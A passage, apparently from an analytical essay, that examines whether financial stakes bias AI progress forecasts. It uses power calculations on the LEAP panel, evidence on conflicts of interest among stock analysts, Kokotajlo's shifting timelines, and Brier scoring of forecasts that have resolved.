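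One possible explanation is that everyone who works on AI is slightly too optimistic about it. Comparing groups of AI experts with each other could never reveal a bias they all share. More recent forecasts fit this explanation less well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. They also gave a slightly earlier date for AGI, 2047 against 2050. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. If working in AI made people too optimistic, experts should have given the earlier dates.

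### How large a bias could the panel have missed?

The smallest gap that a comparison can reliably detect depends mainly on the size of the smaller group. Measured in standard deviations of the panellists' answers, it is approximately:

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. For the 20 employees of the five leading companies and the other 319 experts, the square root is 0.23 and the smallest detectable gap is 0.65 standard deviations.

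On the question about work hours, the published figures imply that the experts' central forecasts had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so a gap of 0.65 standard deviations is about 10 points. The median expert predicted that AI would assist 18% of work hours in 2030, so the company employees would have had to predict roughly 28% for the test to detect the difference reliably. If their stakes had raised their forecasts by five points, the test would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference.

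The table shows the formula's results for several ways of dividing the panel. Not every panellist answers every survey, so the group sizes for the second survey come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest detectable gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the five leading companies and all other experts | 20 and 319 | 0.65 |
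| The same staff plus the 21 from other prominent AI work, and all other experts | 41 and 298 | 0.47 |
| Whole industry group and all other experts | 76 and 263 | 0.36 |
| Industry and economists in the second survey | 57 and 60 | 0.52 |
| All experts and the public | 339 and 1,400 | 0.17 |

Comparing larger groups makes smaller gaps detectable, but it also dilutes any bias specific to frontier company staff. Suppose working for one of the five frontier companies raises a person's forecasts by 0.65 standard deviations, and the other 56 people in the industry group have no bias. The average for the whole group then rises by only 0.17 standard deviations, and a comparison between all 76 industry respondents and the 68 economists would detect that gap less than one time in five. None of the 408 published comparisons separated frontier company staff from the rest of the industry group, so they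 could easily have missed a substantial bias among those staff.

Detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 120 employees of leading companies, six times as many as the panel had. Surveying the same 20 people more times would help only a little, because it would average out careless answers but those 20 could still happen to be more optimistic or pessimistic than their colleagues.

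The Forecasting Research Institute's summaries of later surveys don't report frontier company staff separately from other experts, though some of the questions would suit a test of incentives well. For example, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey that asked how much the top AI companies would be worth per employee. The median expert expected $20 million by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million. Employees with shares in these companies have an obvious reason to hope for a high number, so any motivated belief should be especially strong on this question.

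Other questions could reveal a bias towards predicting little harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median forecast was 50% that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If AI companies' interest in light regulation affects what their staff believe, those staff should give a lower probability of harm than other experts. Staff of safety organisations may benefit from public concern, so a similar bias would lead them to give a higher probability. The institute could make these comparisons using answers it has already collected.

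### The panel and the chief executives

Murphy and colleagues also compared the panel's forecasts with those of the heads of four frontier AI companies, and this gap was wide. In January 2025, Amodei predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In May he said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Musk saw about a 100% chance that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030, and later endorsed a claim that AI and robots would replace all jobs by then. Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, possibly closer to five.

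The median expert expected US white-collar employment to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030. That is well below the 6.8% growth expected if the recent trend continued, but far from the collapse predicted in the forecast Musk endorsed.

Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' position as human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. Hassabis's August 2025 prediction of five to ten years falls outside that range, at 2030 to 2035. He and Musk both lead frontier AI companies and would benefit from excitement about AI, but their dates are years apart, so their stakes alone can't explain the difference.

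The forecasts of chief executives and experts could differ even if ordinary employees had no bias. Chief executives raise money, recruit staff and speak for the company, so they gain more from an exciting forecast than an engineer does. Selection is probably stronger among them too, because someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to found a company to build it. A comparison between four leaders and a panel of experts therefore provides little evidence about the thousands of other employees at these companies.

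Murphy and colleagues also selected the two groups' forecasts differently. They used the median forecast from hundreds of experts, but chose the leaders' statements from about nine months of public remarks, where bold predictions attract the most attention. Some experts also made bold forecasts: a quarter expected AI to assist at least 30% of work hours in 2030. One panellist called the survey's scenario of rapid progress "unhinged", while others thought continued rapid progress likely. Quoting only the four most optimistic panellists would make the panel look much more like the chief executives.

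Differences in definition make the gap even harder to interpret, and Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the leaders' claims and the panel's forecasts aren't directly comparable. Altman did not define AGI in his remark. Amodei's prediction for 2026 or 2027 is about capability, whereas the panel's figure of 18% of work hours in 2030 is about adoption, so both could be right.

Forecasts of catastrophe have the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that Amodei sees a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, while LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. The experts were estimating the chance that more than a tenth of humanity would die within five years, which is less extreme than extinction, so on those definitions the disagreement is even larger than the two numbers suggest.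 However, Amodei's original remark, at an Axios event in September 2025, was about things going very badly and did not specify extinction. Some of the gap may come from how others have paraphrased him.

The panel's median is not a neutral standard either. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that over the previous 18 months AI experts had expected too little progress, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

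Leaders' claims can also influence the panel. One LEAP question asked whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues report that panellists who thought this likely often cited Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one. Panellists who thought it unlikely mostly didn't mention his statement, or dismissed it as corporate talk. If a company's claims are exaggerated and people in every group believe them, all the groups' forecasts will be too optimistic, and comparing them by employer won't reveal the bias.

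### An error in the question about rapid progress

The contrast between leaders and experts relied heavily on a question that the first version of the LEAP paper misreported. The survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer, writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and independently develops new cures for cancer. According to the paper, the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

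The survey had instead asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, as the blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, had spotted the mistake first.

The two questions can have very different answers. Adapting one of titotal's examples, suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. LEAP penalises the square of a forecaster's error, so the best answer is 36%. If it penalised the absolute size of the error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

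Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some panellists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress while others predicted the panel's vote, so it's unclear what the average of 23% measures.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the paper and its announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, told titotal that the error had no large effect on the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the five main findings. The forecasts of white-collar jobs, for example, don't depend on this question. The authors chose the indirect wording because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone will be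 able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. titotal proposes asking panellists for their own probability as well.

The correction doesn't address another of Bouchard's objections. Even the slow scenario has household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, which many experts might consider optimistic. Offering it as the slowest option could lead panellists to treat fast progress as normal.

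These flaws matter less when comparing groups of experts, because every group answered the same question. They still make such comparisons less sensitive, since people who misread a question add noise to their group's answers. The AGI question from 2026 is better for comparing experts with company leaders. It also depends on what most panellists will agree has happened, but it includes a detailed definition and requires a probability and a date. If chief executives answered it under the same conditions as the panel, differences in definition and selective quotation could no longer explain the gap.

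## Comparing forecasts by financial stake and after job changes

Comparing forecasts by employer groups an engineer who holds $50,000 in shares with an early recruit who holds $20 million, though their incentives differ. If money distorts forecasts, it should distort the early recruit's more. Researchers can test this by checking whether forecasts vary with the size of the stake, or whether one person's forecasts change when their stake does, for instance after they take a new job or sell shares. Financial economists have used both designs on stock analysts for decades. Nobody seems to have published a large study of either kind on AI forecasters, few of whom disclose what they own.

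### Forecasts and the size of the stake

The stake-size test is a regression, which finds the line that best fits the data:

forecast = a + (b × stake) + (c × controls) + error

Each person contributes one forecast. As before, b is how many years each million dollars shifts that forecast. The controls are other facts about the person, such as rank, field and any forecast they made before they had a stake.

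The estimate of b is misleading if the controls leave out something related to both the stake and the forecast. Early employees usually own the most, because they received their shares when the company was worth little. Someone who joined an obscure AI start-up in 2019 probably also expected faster progress than someone who joined it in 2025, when it was famous. Senior staff own more shares too, and they see more unreleased work. Comparing people of equal rank who joined in the same year reduces both problems, but their stakes may be too similar for a precise estimate of b.

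An impressive new model can raise the value of employees' shares and also lead everyone to forecast earlier dates, so share values and forecasts will move together over time even if neither affects the other. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing people on the same day, or by measuring stakes in shares instead of dollars. They should also record how large each stake is relative to the person's wealth, since $1 million matters more to someone with no other savings.

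### Analysts whose banks sell the shares

The best evidence on stakes and forecasts comes from initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. An investment bank, called the underwriter, earns a fee for managing the sale, and its analysts then advise investors on whether to buy the same shares. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) reports that analysts who helped win such business could earn bonuses two to four times those of colleagues who didn't. It also quotes a Morgan Stanley memo that stated a policy of avoiding "negative or controversial comments about our clients".

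Michaely and Womack studied 391 American IPOs from 1990 and 1991 and found 214 "buy" recommendations made in the year after each IPO. Analysts at the lead underwriter made 112 of them, and analysts at other firms made 102. The table shows the average abnormal return, which is a share's return minus the return expected from the market, estimated here from companies of similar size.

| Period | Shares recommended by the lead underwriter's analyst | Shares recommended by other analysts |
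|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| The 12 months from it | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Shares recommended by underwriters' analysts did 18 percentage points worse over a year than those recommended by outside analysts, or about 15 points worse after adjusting for company size, timing and industry. They should have done better if the analysts had useful inside knowledge, which they might have gained because underwriters examine a company closely before selling its shares. Underwriters' analysts also tended to recommend shares that had recently fallen, which suggests that they were trying to support the price.

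Fourteen brokers recommended both their own clients and other banks' clients. For 12 of the 14, the other banks' clients performed better. If each broker had been equally likely to do better with either group, the chance of 12 or more doing better with other banks' clients would be less than 1%. Differences in skill between brokers can't explain the result, because each broker is compared only with itself.

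Selection could still explain the 18-point difference. Michaely and Womack point out that a company may choose the bank that values it most highly, in which case the bank's analysts were optimistic before any fee was at stake. Analysts may also become attached to a company they helped bring to market. And outside analysts were free to pick the most promising of several hundred IPOs, while companies expect their underwriter to cover them, so some of the difference may come from that freedom rather than from bias.

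*Conflict or Credibility* defends the conflicted analysts by arguing that their favourable research let companies communicate good inside information that would have been legally risky to state themselves. But the shares in Michaely and Womack's sample lagged afterwards, which should not have happened if investors had understood such signals correctly.

Michaely and Womack recorded only whether a bank was the lead underwriter. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter*, measured the size of the conflict by the share of each employer's revenue that came from investment banking, which also reflects the incentive to win new clients as well as please current ones. Analysts with larger conflicts gave more favourable recommendations, especially during the stock market bubble of the late 1990s. However, share performance over the following year was unrelated to the size of the conflict,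 and investors seemed to discount the advice appropriately. A financial stake can therefore bias forecasts without misleading the audience, at least when the audience knows about the stake.

Financial stakes can also make analysts too pessimistic. According to *Talking Down the Competition*, a research summary from NTU in Singapore, analysts issue more negative forecasts for competitors of their bank's clients than for unrelated firms. The bias is stronger when the client matters more to the bank. The equivalent test in AI would check whether employees of one frontier company predict slower progress for its rivals than neutral experts do, and whether the employees with the most shares predict the slowest progress.

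### Separating strategy from sincere optimism

None of these results shows whether the analysts believed their own advice. In 2014, the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar checked this by comparing analysts' recommendations with their forecasts of company earnings. Small investors tend to take recommendations literally. Professional investors pay more attention to earnings forecasts, and company managers often prefer low forecasts that are easy to beat. A sincerely optimistic analyst should be more positive than other analysts in both. An analyst who wants to attract small investors and please managers would combine a very positive recommendation with a cautious earnings forecast.

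The difference can be written as a score:

two-tongues score = relative optimism of recommendation − relative optimism of earnings forecast

"Relative" means compared with other analysts of the same company. A sincere optimist who is one standard deviation above the others on both measures scores zero, while a strategic analyst who is one above on the recommendation and one below on earnings scores two. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that strategic distortion was common, especially among analysts with stronger incentives to distort. Li and Xing (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, later found that analysts who distorted strategically made less accurate forecasts for the companies concerned, but that doing so helped them keep their jobs or avoid demotion.

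A high score doesn't prove that an individual analyst is dishonest. Someone may sincerely expect weak earnings this year and still think the shares are cheap. Likewise, Amodei may simply believe that customers adopt new technology slowly, which would explain why he is surer about AI's capabilities than about its revenue. A fairer test would compare what an AI company leader tells the public about something, such as next year's revenue, with what the same leader tells lenders who could sue over a false figure.

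A change in the law can help with the problem of selection, because individual analysts don't choose its timing. In the early 2000s, American regulators restricted the links between analysts' research and investment banking. Madureira and colleagues compared recommendations from before and after these reforms. They reported in 2009 that analysts at underwriters were no longer more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations, although they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. If the earlier gap had existed only because companies chose banks that already liked them, there is no obvious reason the reforms should have closed it.

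### Analysts who cover AI companies

No academic study appears to have examined conflicts of interest among analysts who cover frontier AI companies yet, but two large IPOs in 2026 have made one possible. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI, went public on 12 June at $135 a share, and analysts' first valuations varied widely. 杨's article *华尔街对历史性SpaceX IPO极端两极分化！目标价60-190美元*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, lists price targets of $190 from Oppenheimer and $165 from New Street Research. CFRA, a research firm that doesn't underwrite share sales, rated the stock "sell" with a target of $115. Morningstar, another research firm, put the fair value at $60 and gave SpaceX's planned AI data centres in space a 7% chance of success.

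SpaceX's underwriters had to wait 25 days before publishing forecasts. When they did, almost all recommended buying and predicted a price above $200, while the shares were trading at around $152, according to Associated Press' *Wall Street banks are sky-high about SpaceX, but investors remain cautious* (2026). 赵's *静默期一结束，华尔街便迫不及待唱多SpaceX* reports targets of $205 from Goldman Sachs and $300 from Morgan Stanley, which both helped lead the share sale.

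This looks like the pattern from 1990 and 1991, but the banks' numbers aren't fully comparable with Morningstar's. The banks' analysts had more than three extra weeks of information, and they set targets for 12 to 18 months ahead, whereas Morningstar estimated what the shares were worth at the time. The banks also disagreed with each other. Goldman Sachs predicted that SpaceX would have revenue of $474 billion in 2030, including $322 billion from AI, while Morgan Stanley predicted $319 billion in total but set the higher price target. The revenue figures are AI forecasts that anyone can check in 2031, and the two banks' similar stakes can't explain the gap between them.

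Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’ as stock slips* (Chittum, 2026) reports that within a week Needham, Wedbush and Canaccord Genuity all recommended buying, with price targets between $120 and $150, although the stock had slipped to $81.92. Underwriters usually stay silent for the first few weeks after an IPO, so these firms were probably not underwriters. In that case, fees from this IPO would not explain their optimism, though they might hope to win Anthropic's business later.

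If Anthropic's underwriters also wait 25 days, their analysts can publish revenue forecasts from mid-December. Researchers could decide now, before the results are known, how to compare these forecasts with those of outside analysts. One IPO would not provide enough analysts for a firm conclusion, but other AI companies may also go public.

### Following people who change jobs

AI researchers change employers often, which allows a test that compares each person with themselves. The regression is:

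forecast = personal baseline + date effect + (b × stake) + (d × access) + error

Each person now contributes several forecasts, and the date effect accounts for news that shifts everyone's forecasts. "Access" equals one while the person can see a company's unreleased work and zero otherwise, so d measures the effect of inside knowledge. The regression can separate b from d only if some people's stakes and access change at different times.

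The biggest remaining problem is that people change jobs because their views have changed. Suppose an engineer who expects AGI in 2028 becomes convinced in January that current methods will stall, and changes the forecast to 2036. The engineer resigns in June and sells $2 million in shares. In the next yearly survey, the forecast date is eight years later and the stake is $2 million smaller, so b appears to be −4 even though money had no influence. A monthly survey would show that the change of mind came first. The same mistake can happen with new recruits, because some apply to AI companies because they have recently decided that AGI is near.

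Changes that employees don't time themselves are more informative, such as lay-offs, a start-up's collapse, and vesting dates, when shares become the employee's property. If a quarter of an employee's shares vest after exactly one year, their stake becomes more secure that day, while their knowledge of the company's work grows gradually. But employees know the date in advance, so their beliefs might start to shift before then.

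### Daniel Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo is probably the best-known forecaster who has joined and left a frontier AI company. He joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. OpenAI's exit agreement barred former staff from criticising the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, and told The New York Times that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares.

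His median date for AGI had been around 2050, but by 2021 he had moved it to about 2030. By late 2023, when he was at OpenAI, it was 2027, and he kept that date after he resigned. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit he leads, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within about three years. His own median was 2028 by then, and in November 2025 he described it as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

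Most of Kokotajlo's move towards earlier dates therefore happened before he had any OpenAI shares. The further shift to 2027 could have come from the shares, from seeing unreleased models, or from public events such as the launch of ChatGPT. His resignation doesn't help separate these causes, because OpenAI's reversal let him keep his stake. He risked $1.7 million for the freedom to criticise the company, which is good evidence that he doesn't just say whatever pays best, but not that his dates are right.

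His later revisions are also ambiguous. In 2025 he predicted a later date for AGI, which went against the interest of an organisation that warns about imminent AGI, since it may attract more donations and attention if AGI seems close. The change is also consistent with an honest response to slower progress than he had expected.

Comparing Kokotajlo with other researchers doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on how the change is measured. Between 2021 and 2023, his date moved three years earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the researchers' date moved 13 years earlier, so he moved fewer years than people without his stake. But he moved more in proportion to the expected wait, which fell by more than half for him, from nine years to four, and by just over a third for them, from 38 years to 24. The periods and definitions of AGI also differ.

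Even with a perfect comparison group, one person's forecasts could reliably show only a very large effect. If individual forecasts typically shift by about five years for reasons unrelated to money, joining a company would have to shift a forecast by about 14 years for the effect to show up reliably in a single person. Kokotajlo may also be unrepresentative, since he is famous partly because he left in protest, and employees who leave quietly may have changed their forecasts quite differently.

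### Academics with industry funding

Comparisons often use university researchers as the group without a financial stake, but some of them receive company money. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched almost 11,000 papers from three leading machine learning conferences held between 2015 and 2019. Among papers whose authors listed only academic employers, 15–20% mentioned a company in the acknowledgements. Only three papers in the whole collection contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

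The search looked for company names, so it may have counted authors who only thanked a colleague at Google. It also missed researchers who had a second job at a company and didn't mention it. The figures are old, and NeurIPS, one of the three conferences, introduced funding disclosures in 2020. Still, the figures show why academics shouldn't be treated as a group with no stake. If stakes made company staff forecast AGI six years too early, and 18% of the academics in a survey had equally large stakes, the survey would show a gap of only about five years between the two groups.

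Nobody appears to have tested whether company grants change academics' AI forecasts. Hagendorff and Meding cite medical studies in which financial incentives measurably influenced doctors who believed they were unbiased, which is a reason to look for motivated belief among academics too. They also cite research suggesting that disclosure can backfire, because experts who have admitted a conflict may feel free to exaggerate. Researchers should therefore collect funding information privately as well as read public disclosures.

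### The data a large study would need

A convincing study would need each participant's shares, options and vesting dates, along with grants, book contracts and any investments that would pay off if AI companies failed. Participants might report these in broad ranges to a trusted third party that publishes only averages. The study would also need to record when participants gained and lost access to unreleased systems, and to collect monthly forecasts that use fixed definitions, starting at least a year before their stakes changed.

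The number of participants needed depends on how much people's forecasts change for other reasons. If changes in individual forecasts have a standard deviation of five years, detecting a two-year effect 80% of the time would take about 100 people who join AI companies and 100 similar people who don't. With a standard deviation of ten years, it would take almost 400 in each group. The LEAP panel has 339 experts, and only some of them will change jobs.

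Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Outsiders can't check this independence without ownership records. The records should also cover safety researchers whose grants are about to end and sceptics who have just signed a book contract, because a study limited to AI company shareholders would mainly test for bias towards fast progress.

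## Checking resolved forecasts for errors in the forecaster's favour

Old forecasts and their outcomes are mostly public, unlike records of who owns what. If a stake in fast progress biases forecasts, people who hold one should overestimate the pace of progress more than other people do, and people who gain from slow progress should underestimate it. Sarma and colleagues list a shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, but by late 2026 enough narrow forecasts had resolved to begin testing for this bias.

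### Signed error and the Brier score

For a forecast of a date, the signed error is the forecast year minus the actual year. The mathematician Terence Tao recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A mathematician working with AI proved it in November 2026, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Tao's signed error is therefore +24 years, which means he expected slower progress than occurred. For quantities such as test scores, a positive error means the forecaster expected faster progress than occurred. For example, a forecast of 88% for a score that turns out to be 81% has an error of +7 points.

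For a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast three AI milestones, and only the first happens.

| Milestone | Happened? | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
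| First | Yes | 80% | 20% |
| Second | No | 70% | 30% |
| Third | No | 60% | 40% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average signed error | | +0.37 | −0.03 |

Ana and Ben have the same Brier score, but only Ana's forecasts were too high overall. She expected 2.1 milestones and Ben expected 0.9, and one happened. Squaring removes the direction of an error, so a Brier score can't reveal bias by itself. The average signed error keeps the direction, but it can't measure accuracy because large errors in opposite directions cancel.

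A clear lean in the errors is evidence of incentive-driven bias only if it matches the forecasters' stakes, since everyone may have made the same mistake about the evidence. An accurate forecast can also be biased. Suppose the public evidence pointed to 2032 for a milestone that arrived in 2028. An employee of an AI company knew enough to say 2030, but her shares in the company led her to say 2028. Her signed error is zero, even though her forecast was two years earlier than her knowledge supported.

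### Forecasts that are still open

Ten forecasters each predict a different year, from 2024 to 2033, for a milestone that will arrive in 2029. By the end of 2026, three forecasts have proved too early and the other seven are still open. Anyone who tallies the results then would conclude that AI forecasters always predict too early. Once the milestone arrives, the tally is five too early, one correct and four too late.

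Questions with a distant deadline create the opposite distortion. A question such as "Will AI do this by 2040?" can resolve as yes on any day, but as no only in 2040. The 2040 questions resolved so far have therefore all resolved as yes, and scoring them alone makes it look as if forecasters expected progress to be too slow. A fair tally includes every forecast whose deadline has passed and excludes the rest, even those that have already resolved.

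### LEAP's forecast of a Millennium Prize Problem

In August and September 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A year later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by an internal AI system that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day using several checking programs.

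The experts' forecasts look much too slow, but the question's resolution rules complicate the scoring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also co-wrote the LEAP paper, explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, recognises the solution. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof from 2026 therefore can't qualify before late 2028.

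| Deadline | Median expert | Brier score if the 2026 proofs count at once | Brier score under the Clay rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01, almost certainly |
| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.64 if Clay recognises a proof in time, 0.04 if not |
| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.16 if Clay recognises a proof, 0.36 if not |

The experts' forecasts for 2027 were far too low if judged as forecasts of AI's ability, but slightly too high if judged as forecasts of whether the prize committee would recognise a proof by then. Many panellists who gave low forecasts cited the two-year rule, so we can't tell from their forecasts how good they expected AI to be at mathematics. Mayland, who had also read the rule, gave 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. Clay took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution to a Millennium problem, and the same delay would put recognition of the 2026 proofs in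 2033, after the 2030 deadline.

Other conditions could also cause problems. If AI only assisted, five specialists must agree that its part "likely could not have been produced without the AI". Mathematicians are now working through a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Alpöge released computer code instead of a traditional paper, so the two-year period may not have started. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's result solves the Clay problem as written, but that some mathematicians may call the method a loophole because it depends on an outside force acting on the fluid.

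None of this affects a comparison between groups that answered the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute found that all categories of experts, including people in industry, gave similar answers. If stakes in AI companies made the industry group more optimistic, their answers to this question didn't show it.

Public statements differed far more. In January 2025 Hassabis said his company was close to solving one of the problems and expected to do so within "a year or year and a half", or by about July 2026. His forecast was two months too early if any company's proof counts, and wrong if he meant only his own project, because another company got there first. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said "we're very far away" from AI contributing anything serious on these problems. The president, who had no AI product to sell, was much further off than Hassabis.

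Inside knowledge didn't always help. OpenAI set its system to work on all six remaining Millennium problems on 1 September 2026, and the researcher Noam Brown said "we didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). LEAP's superforecasters later gave a 10% chance that one more Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.81, unless the Clay rules apply to that question too.

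### Forecasters without company shares

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 offers a larger sample. In it, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
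|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these are scored as four yes-or-no forecasts, the average Brier score is 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Both groups would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

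The experts' better scores on AI may reflect a general optimism about technology as much as knowledge of AI. The tournament also covered climate technology, where both groups expected progress too soon. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For the capture of carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' forecast was 60 times the actual amount and the superforecasters' was 32 times.

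Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. So neither safety organisations nor their critics can use these results to argue that the better forecasters agree with them.

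At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mostly through X and the site's newsletter, to predict AI's progress in 2025. This group had a more obvious leaning. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would be extremely bad. People who hold or spread such views for a living would gain from fast progress on every measure. The table compares the median forecasts with the outcomes in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

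| Kind of forecast | Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 | Slightly too slow |
| Capability | SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Capability | Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Capability | OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
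| Capability | FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Adoption | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Social effect | Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too fast |

These errors have no consistent direction. A group that wanted to show AI was advancing quickly would be unlikely to predict only half the actual revenue. The respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were also about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected them later. The forecasts clearly erred towards alarm only on public concern, the one social effect in the table. Epoch AI wrote its analysis with AI Digest and Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. These organisations have an interest in showing that people who expect fast progress forecast well, but benchmark scores and revenue figures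 are hard to grade generously.

Some of the error came from forecasters correcting for a bias that didn't exist. Many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, which might attract scrutiny, so they lowered their forecasts. The companies published the high scores anyway.

Poor baseline figures caused errors that had nothing to do with incentives. The survey gave the three companies' revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI that was several months old. The real total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Most respondents thought a tripling was near the top of the plausible range, and tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still well short of the outcome. In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues told panellists that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours, but later research suggested 4.1%, so forecasts made by multiplying the 2% baseline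 will tend to be too low.

Forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks before. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found this in forecasts that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, based on the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved by the time of the analysis. The same forecasters overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated growth in economic indicators, but by no more than chance could explain.

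### Amodei on code and unemployment

In March 2025 Amodei said that within three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the code. The latest deadline was September 2025. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so an error on the fast side would match his stake. Whether he was wrong depends partly on what "the code" means, a question that readers of a list of AI predictions by the LessWrong user jessicata argued over:

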